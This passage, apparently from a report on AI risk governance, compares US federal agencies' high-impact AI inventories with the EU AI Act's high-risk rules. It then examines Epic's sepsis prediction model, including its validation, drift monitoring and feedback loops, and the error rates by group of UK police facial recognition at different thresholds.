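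Even the growth in agencies' reported AI uses since 2024 depends on the baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, from a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Some of the increase also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research and development, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

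The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, calls 215 of its 367 uses high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services lists 447 uses, 89 of them in health and medicine by Brookings' count, but calls only two high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data file. The two departments do different work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

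Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, even though their purposes were on the presumed list. Many argued that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks it would be easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would cover many minor tools, and agencies would have to test each use less thoroughly.

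Brookings also matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of these 32, agencies again cited the "principal basis" test.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the uses that met every practice. Agencies had to report on the practices only for deployed high-impact uses, and Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information. In AI Analytics' tally, agencies reported a completed impact assessment for only 37 of the 445 uses, so at most 37 can have every practice reported as in place. They reported completed testing for 45, established monitoring for 40 and an established appeal process for 16. About 317 entries are blank on each question,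 but these include pilots and unfinished systems, for which agencies didn't have to answer. Agencies may also have done work they didn't report, and several added detail to their own lists around the deadline.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

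The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant seldom makes decisions that affect people's rights. But relabelling takes much less work than testing, so outsiders need to see the reasons. When Homeland Security updated its list, FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had removed the high-impact label from an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a justification.

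Waivers have been rare. FedScoop describes only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool that finds lessons learned in documents. The department didn't class the tool as high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

Extensions were common under the previous memo, issued in March 2024. Agencies got extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 uses they had flagged at that point, MeriTalk reported, and independent evaluation was one of the practices they most often asked to postpone. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions.

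All these figures also omit any AI use that was not listed. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The inventory identified no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general called for better classification in September.

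### The EU rule: "high-risk" systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its testing duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. These duties apply to both private companies and public bodies. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check under existing EU law, as many medical devices do, or if it is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

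A provider can claim an exemption from the Annex III list for its own system, and no authority has to agree beforehand. It must conclude that the system poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
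- prepares material for a human assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their finances, health or performance at work.

A provider claiming the exemption must write down its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the registration but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption there, so the database shows which condition a provider relies on but not its reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment. The US rule is stricter here because it requires agencies to publish their reasons, though Customs and Border Protection evidently didn't.

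For a high-risk system, the provider must run tests before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen. For example, the provider of a claims-screening program might decide that a test should show, with 95% confidence, that the program wrongly flags fewer than 5% of valid claims. In a test on 1,000 valid claims, the program would pass with 38 wrong flags or fewer. It would fail with 45, even though the observed rate would be 4.5%, because a program with a true rate of 5% could easily produce that result by luck.

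The provider chooses both the 5% and the 95%, because the Act specifies neither. Technical standards should eventually give more guidance, but they are late. Providers also check their own compliance for most Annex III systems, and outside bodies are involved only for some biometric systems. The Act still goes further than NIST's framework. It requires providers to set their thresholds before the test and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so buyers can compare suppliers.

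After sale, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations using the system must monitor it too, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the 2026 amendment made it voluntary.

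The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union gives the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. These dates now apply:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to Annex III systems |
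| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit is enough to count as being on the market. A company that sells a single copy of its hiring program on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without running the required tests. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change their systems as little as possible. Machinery is no longer covered by the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

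### Four systems under both rules

The table sorts four hypothetical systems, first as if a US federal agency used them and then as if a public body in the EU did.

| System | US federal agency | EU public body |
|---|---|---|
| Scores benefit claims and holds payment on those it flags | High-impact | High-risk |
| Ranks job applicants for a recruiter, who decides | Presumed high-impact, but probably exempt in practice | High-risk, with no exemption |
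| Marks suspected growths during a colonoscopy | High-impact | High-risk, as a medical device |
| Translates the papers in an asylum file for the official who decides the case | Presumed high-impact | Probably exempt, if the provider claims it |

The claims program is high-impact under the US rules and high-risk under the EU Act. Its score alone can stop a payment, so the score is the principal basis for that action even though a clerk checks it later. If the US agency used the scores only to decide which claims clerks read first, and paid everyone in the meantime, it could argue that the program was no longer high-impact. An EU provider couldn't use that argument, because the program would still be profiling claimants.

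They differ on the hiring program for the same reason. Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The EU rule applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because evaluating candidates is on its list and ranking them involves profiling. The EU's approach seems sounder for this system, because a recruiter with 600 applications and a ranked list may never open number 400, in which case that applicant is rejected on the ranking alone.

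The US rule is stricter for the translation program. Vought's list includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision, whereas the AI Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work. But a mistranslated date can make an honest asylum seeker look like a liar, and an official who doesn't know the original language has no way to notice the error.

Both rules cover the colonoscopy program, but the US rule requires the hospital to have tested it by April 2026, while the EU rule requires the manufacturer to test it from August 2028. The EU result will describe the product in general, not how it performs with one hospital's patients and equipment.

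### Risk matrices

Neither rule ranks the systems on its list. Veterans Affairs can't test 215 high-impact uses at once, and should start with the riskiest. Many organisations estimate risk with a matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each risk goes into a cell, and the cell's score or colour sets its priority.

Suppose a benefits agency scores each possible failure from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for severity. The likelihood score is 1 if the chance of the failure happening within a year is below 10%, 2 if it is between 10% and 50%, and 3 if it is higher. The severity score is 1 if the failure would cost less than $100,000, 2 if it would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and 3 if it would cost more. The agency multiplies the two scores and deals with the highest-scoring failure first.

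| Failure | Chance in a year | Cost | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translation program garbles a batch of letters | 55% | $110,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $60,500 |
| An update makes the screening program stop valid payments | 45% | $950,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $427,500 |

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost. The faulty update has an expected loss seven times as large as that of the letters, but the matrix ranks the letters first. This is because the two likelihoods, which are 10 percentage points apart, happen to fall in different bands, while the two costs, which are $840,000 apart, fall in the same band.

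Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described this fault and a worse one in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The worse fault can appear in a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each into two bands at 0.5. If common failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the two scores might add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 then gets a medium rating, because its likelihood is high, and has an expected loss of 0.09. A risk that scores 0.375 on both gets a low rating but has a larger expected loss, 0.14. The same reversal occurs whenever a medium-rated risk is compared with a low-rated one, so an agency would do better to choose between them by tossing a coin than by following the matrix. Cox also calculated that typical matrices can rank less than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks correctly and unambiguously.

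One reply from users of matrices is that nobody has the numbers. If the agency knew that the chance was 45% and the cost $950,000, it wouldn't need a matrix, and for a new system its staff may only be able to say "fairly likely". Staff often do lack exact numbers, but if they can choose a band, they can usually also write down a range, such as 30% to 60%. The range at least shows when a risk lies near a boundary.

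Another reply is that expected loss is the wrong test, because an organisation may reasonably fear one disaster more than many small losses that add up to the same amount. This is a fair objection to Cox's test, but it doesn't justify the matrix in the table, which put the cheaper failure first. Users also value the discussion that a matrix prompts between engineers, lawyers and managers, but they could have the same discussion about ranges.

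The best reply is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below it, on both axes, and to add the scores instead of multiplying them. Any two risks whose totals differ by two or more are then in the right order, though those with closer totals may not be. With likelihood bands of 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, the garbled letters and the faulty update fall into the same cell, and the agency has to go back to its estimates to choose between them.

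## A hospital sepsis alarm: baselines and repeated testing

A hospital that ranked its AI systems by expected harm would probably put its sepsis alarm near the top. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are hard to recognise while the condition develops. An alarm can do harm by missing a case or by going off so often that nurses stop responding.

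Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses the data in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, typically every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

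### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It told customers that the model's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83.

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on how common sepsis is, which makes it useful for comparing models. For the same reason, a hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

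In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 of the university's patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the alarm threshold at 6, the setting Michigan used, the stays divided as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
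| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 18% of all stays, but its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 12%, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model caught, only 183 were not already getting antibiotics in good time, so there were 38 alarms for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

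Epic told TechTarget in a statement that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. It also objected that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning needed before real use and had set the threshold so low that it flagged many patients. The first point is fair, since 183 is a lot of patients. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and although a higher one would have reduced false alarms, the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. Changing the threshold would also have left the AUC the same.

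### Definitions, timing and patients

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not think that Epic had miscalculated. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Michigan used a definition closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

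The choice of sepsis definition alone can change the AUC substantially. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, and compared the same scores against three definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on the one US hospitals use for quality reporting (2,366 sepsis cases), 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases), and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, an international definition common in research (5,832 cases).

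Timing matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the model's first version using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. It calculated the same metrics three times, changing only which of the model's predictions were counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
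| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could go up, so counting this later score in a test meant crediting the model for what the doctor already suspected. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered some test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers left out everything after that first order, the alarm was right about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

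The last row may be a slightly unfair test, because the model has less data early in a stay. An order for a blood test also doesn't prove that the doctor had recognised sepsis. But an alarm is most useful before anyone has acted, so a hospital deciding whether to buy one should give more weight to the last row than to the first.

The third source of difference is which patients each hospital sees. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters, in which the first version's performance varied among hospitals. The Mass General Brigham results suggest one reason. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any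 of them had sepsis. It is easy to rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with septic shock, so a hospital that includes many such pairs will report a higher AUC.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It adopted the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis because doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it determine that this was the best one for the purpose, the company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version also lets each hospital train the model on data from its own past patients.

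*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
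|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, the AUC Epic reported, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outside researchers found. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14%. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Unlike the first version, it also still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis.

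The thresholds are the strongest evidence in the table for local validation. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more false alarms than it expected.

The bottom row leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard those patients' scores from that hour. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the alarm caught there from 60% to about 42%.

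False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, though silencing repeat alerts would reduce the burden. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alarm saves lives.

Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

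### Covid-19 and the number of alerts

A good result at installation may not last. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the first version's alerts before and after Covid-19 arrived. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 case, the 24 hospitals together averaged 10,159 patients a day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after it, the hospitals averaged 6,634 patients a day, and 1,363 of them (21%) set off an alert.

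This rise was partly due to hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients from the count. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day may have been correct, because the patients were sicker, or the model may have flagged Covid-19 as the bacterial sepsis that hospitals' routines were designed for. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell which from their figures.

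Nurses at Michigan could tell there were too many alerts without knowing the cause. They complained, and the university paused the alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient.

### Repeating the test

A hospital that follows NIST's advice to test a sepsis alarm again after release must make several decisions, starting with the baseline. To detect drift, it needs a baseline result from its own patients. Mass General Brigham got one by running the alarm's second version for five and a half months in 2024 and storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The baseline record should state the definition of sepsis, which predictions count, which patients count and the threshold. If any of these changes later, the hospital can no longer compare the new figures with the old.

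The hospital then has to decide how often to test. It can count alerts every day because counting them requires no diagnoses, and daily counts would have shown the Covid-19 surge. Staff can measure error rates only once they know who had sepsis, so monthly tests are more realistic for those. The hospital also needs an extra test after a software update, a new treatment guideline or a change of laboratory equipment.

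Someone then has to check all the patients for sepsis, including those who set off no alarm. Applying a fixed rule to their records takes little work and is consistent, but the results don't fully match the judgments of doctors who read the whole file. The hospital can measure the disagreement by having doctors review a random sample of records in each test.

Once it has the outcomes, the hospital can compare each month's error rate with its control limits, which mark the range that chance alone would normally produce. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend this method, which comes from factories, for hospital AI. If the baseline false positive rate is 4%, as at MetroHealth, and staff check 1,000 patients without sepsis every month, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points. Limits set three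 standard deviations either side of 4% are 2.1% and 5.9%.

If the true rate rises to 6%, there will be 50% more false alarms, but the rate will be barely above the upper limit of 5.9%. Because the measured rate varies by chance, it will exceed that limit in only about 57% of months. The hospital has a 92% chance of noticing the rise within three months. If it checks only 200 patients a month, the upper limit is 8.2% and the chance of noticing in any one month drops to about 10%.

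The hospital can also work backwards from the rise it wants to detect. If *p₀* is the old rate and *p₁* the new one, the number of patients it needs each month is

*n* = [(3√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + *z*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*)]²

where *z* depends on how sure it wants to be. For an 80% chance of detection within the month, *z* is 0.84 and *n* comes to about 1,550. For a 90% chance, *z* is 1.28 and *n* is about 2,000. Narrower limits of 1.96 standard deviations would bring the 80% figure down to about 850 patients. But they would also produce a false signal roughly once every 20 months for each metric, compared with once in about 30 years for the wider ones, and a hospital that tracks ten metrics would be chasing a phantom every other month.

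Missed cases are the more dangerous error, but a monthly chart is worse at detecting a rise in them because sepsis is rare. A thousand patients might include 40 with sepsis. If the alarm normally misses 40% of them, the chart's limits run from 17% to 63%, so misses could rise from 16 to 25 a month without crossing the upper limit.

A cumulative sum chart, which Feng and colleagues also describe, helps detect small but lasting changes. Each month the hospital subtracts a reference value from the measured rate and adds the difference to a running total, which is set to zero if it would go negative. For a rise in false positives from 4% to 6%, the natural reference value is the midpoint, 5%. Two months at 5.5% would each be inside the ordinary chart's limits, but they would bring the total to 1 percentage point. With 1,000 patients a month, the hospital could set a limit of 0.9 points on the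 total and get false signals about as rarely as with the ordinary chart. The second month would exceed that limit and trigger an investigation.

The investigation should establish what changed. Feng and colleagues separate changes in the patients or the recorded data from changes in the relationship between the data and the disease. If a laboratory starts sending results late, the recorded data change, and the remedy is to fix the feed. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, the patients change, and the alarm may only need a new threshold. If a new treatment guideline changes what a low blood pressure reading implies, the model probably needs retraining. A retrained model is in effect a new one, so it needs another silent run and another baseline. If nobody can find the cause quickly, or the error rate is higher than the hospital will tolerate, the hospital can switch the alarm off, as Michigan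 did.

This work requires statisticians, clinicians and IT staff, and Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up permanent units for it. A large hospital group could afford one, but a 25-bed rural hospital would lack the staff and have too few sepsis cases for a useful chart. It would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

### When the alarm changes the outcome

Even a well-run programme of this kind can underestimate an alarm's accuracy, because doctors treat the patients it flags. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its alarm flags 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would go into septic shock, as would 20 of the other 900, so the alarm's precision is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, only 10 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones go into shock. The measured precision is then 10% and the measured sensitivity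 33%. A manager who trusted those figures might scrap an alarm that had helped doctors prevent 30 cases of septic shock.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a "victim of its own success". Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced the effect with a published hospital model. They changed the recorded outcomes to simulate clinicians treating more of the flagged patients. The model stayed the same, but its AUC fell as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective.

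The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture, a laboratory test for microbes, and give antibiotics. An alarm that prompts doctors to do both can therefore help to create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results. But they note that the share of patients with sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. This is reassuring about the comparison between versions but less so about the absolute figures, because the old alerts may have had the same effect for years.

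In the worst case, a prediction causes the harm it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, in a hospital that reserves its artificial lung for those with at least 10%. The patients don't get the artificial lung, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance of survival for such patients falls to zero.

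The most direct remedy is to withhold the alarm from a random group of patients and measure its accuracy on them. But once staff rely on the alarm, withholding it may put those patients at risk, and few hospitals would be comfortable with that. Ansari and colleagues instead propose a correction. In its simplest form, it divides the number of cases the alarm prevented by the number of alarms and adds the result to the measured precision. In the example, adding 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, to the measured 10% gives the true 40%.

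Nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment, so the number of prevented cases, 30, has to be estimated. The researchers estimate it from the treatment's effect on similar patients, which works only if they have accounted for everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. Their method is also limited to models that make one prediction per patient or stay, whereas a sepsis alarm makes dozens. For now, a hospital's best protection is probably a good silent baseline and a record of how often staff act on the alarm. If accuracy falls while staff are following most of the alerts, the hospital should check whether patients are doing better before concluding that the model has got worse.

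### How many hospitals test their models?

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's summary of a study published in January 2025. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, as MedTech Dive also reported. The figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association.

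A government analysis of the same survey found much higher rates of testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of hospitals with such models tested them for accuracy in 2023 and 73% tested them for bias. The rates are probably higher because Chang and colleagues include hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models. Without those hospitals, their 2023 figures are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost the same as in the other study.

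| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | At least a few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after installation | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Thorough testing has become more common, but the last column shows that about one in five respondents could not say whether their hospital checks its models for bias. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, and a hospital that sets a baseline and acts on bad results would presumably have told that person. The percentages are also self-reported by the 51% of hospitals that replied, and a single check on 50 patients may count the same as a monthly control chart. Smaller, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing. The American Hospital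 Association (2026) has included questions about AI in this year's survey too.

Regulators expect monitoring but leave most of the detail to others. Neither the US rules for federal agencies, which cover Veterans Affairs hospitals, nor the EU's AI Act sets an interval or a sample size for monitoring. Feng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, required manufacturers to leave an algorithm unchanged after approval. This prevents careless updates but also stops the model from adapting when the patients change. Balcarcel and colleagues instead want regulators to require regular recalibration and surveillance after installation.

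US hospitals may soon have a more pressing reason to test again. Dutta and colleagues note that a proposed national measure of hospital deaths would use the CDC's surveillance definition of sepsis. The second version's AUC was lower under that definition than under the other two they tried.

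## UK police facial recognition: error rates by group and the choice of threshold

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. UK police use a facial recognition system whose error rates differ very widely between groups at some settings. Police chiefs learned this in September 2024 and raised the system's threshold, which made the differences much smaller. They reversed the change the following month because searches were producing fewer leads.

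### How a search works

A search starts with an image of someone the police want to identify, perhaps from a security camera, phone or doorbell. A trained operator submits it to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police take these photographs when they detain someone, so the database includes people who have not been convicted. UK police forces and law enforcement agencies make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

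The algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, scores each custody photograph for its similarity to the image. It lists the photographs that score above a threshold, with the most similar first. If the operator thinks one of them shows the right person, an investigating officer checks it too. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence, not evidence, so the officer must find other grounds before acting on it.

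A search can miss the right person or return the wrong one. If the person in the image has no photograph in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong. Such a mistake could harm someone unconnected to the crime who was once held at a police station and looks like the suspect.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In winter 2023, the Home Office and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. NPL's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches using images of 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and some of them police cadets under 18. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the images in 2022, taking photos with a custody-style camera, a smartphone and a digital camera, and gathering the volunteers' own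 selfies.

NPL searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. This gave two metrics:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photograph.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone at all.

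With no threshold, the algorithm put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates for everyone who isn't in the database, so police need a threshold. The table converts NPL's rates into errors per 10,000 searches of each kind.

| Threshold | Person in the database: right photograph missed | Person not in the database: false candidate list |
|---|---|---|
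| 0.90 | 810 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 270 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 3,260 |

Suppose the police make 10,000 searches and half of the people they are looking for are in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 275 more of them and adds ten false lists. Lowering it to 0.80 finds another 80 and adds 125 false lists. Going down to 0.75 finds only 25 more people and adds 520 false lists, or 21 for each extra person found. The last step, to 0.70, adds 65 false lists for each extra person found. If fewer of the people are in the database, this ratio is higher at every step.

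### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At those rates, out of every 10,000 searches in each group for people not in the database, 4, 400 and 550 respectively would wrongly return possible matches. The next table also divides the groups by sex. Its last two columns apply the rates to 10,000 searches with the same ethnic and sex mix as arrests in England and Wales, which NPL used as a stand-in for real searches.

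| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | False lists per 10,000 searches for this group | Searches, if they follow arrests | Expected false lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0 | 6,920 | 0 |
| White women | 0.1% | 10 | 1,330 | 1 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 530 | 720 | 38 |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 300 | 70 | 2 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 | 860 | 3 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 | 100 | 10 |

The 5.5% for Black subjects averages two very different rates. An evaluator who compared ethnic groups and separately compared women with men would have missed the 9.9% rate. This is why NIST's Playbook recommends looking at people who belong to several groups at once.

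Black women have by far the highest rate, but about 70% of the false lists in the last column come from searches for Asian men, because the police arrest many more Asian men than Black women. The candidates on a false list mostly belong to the same group as the person in the image, so an Asian man with an old custody photograph has more reason to worry than the rate alone would suggest.

These rates come from small groups. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for such images could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The standard error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer caused all of that group's false matches. Newspapers have reported that the algorithm wrongly matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, but that ratio could easily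 have come out at 30 or 300. The existence of a gap is much more certain, because chance alone would produce differences as large as those between white and other subjects, or between Black women and Black men, less than once in a thousand tests.

Ratios are also a treacherous way to compare thresholds. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects is about 140 times the white rate, and at 0.70 it is only about four times as high (51.0% against 11.6%). Someone who judged fairness by the ratio would conclude that 0.70 was the fairer setting. But the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 39, and both groups are far worse off. (New York City's hiring-tool law relies on a ratio too, of the rates at which a tool selects people from each group.)

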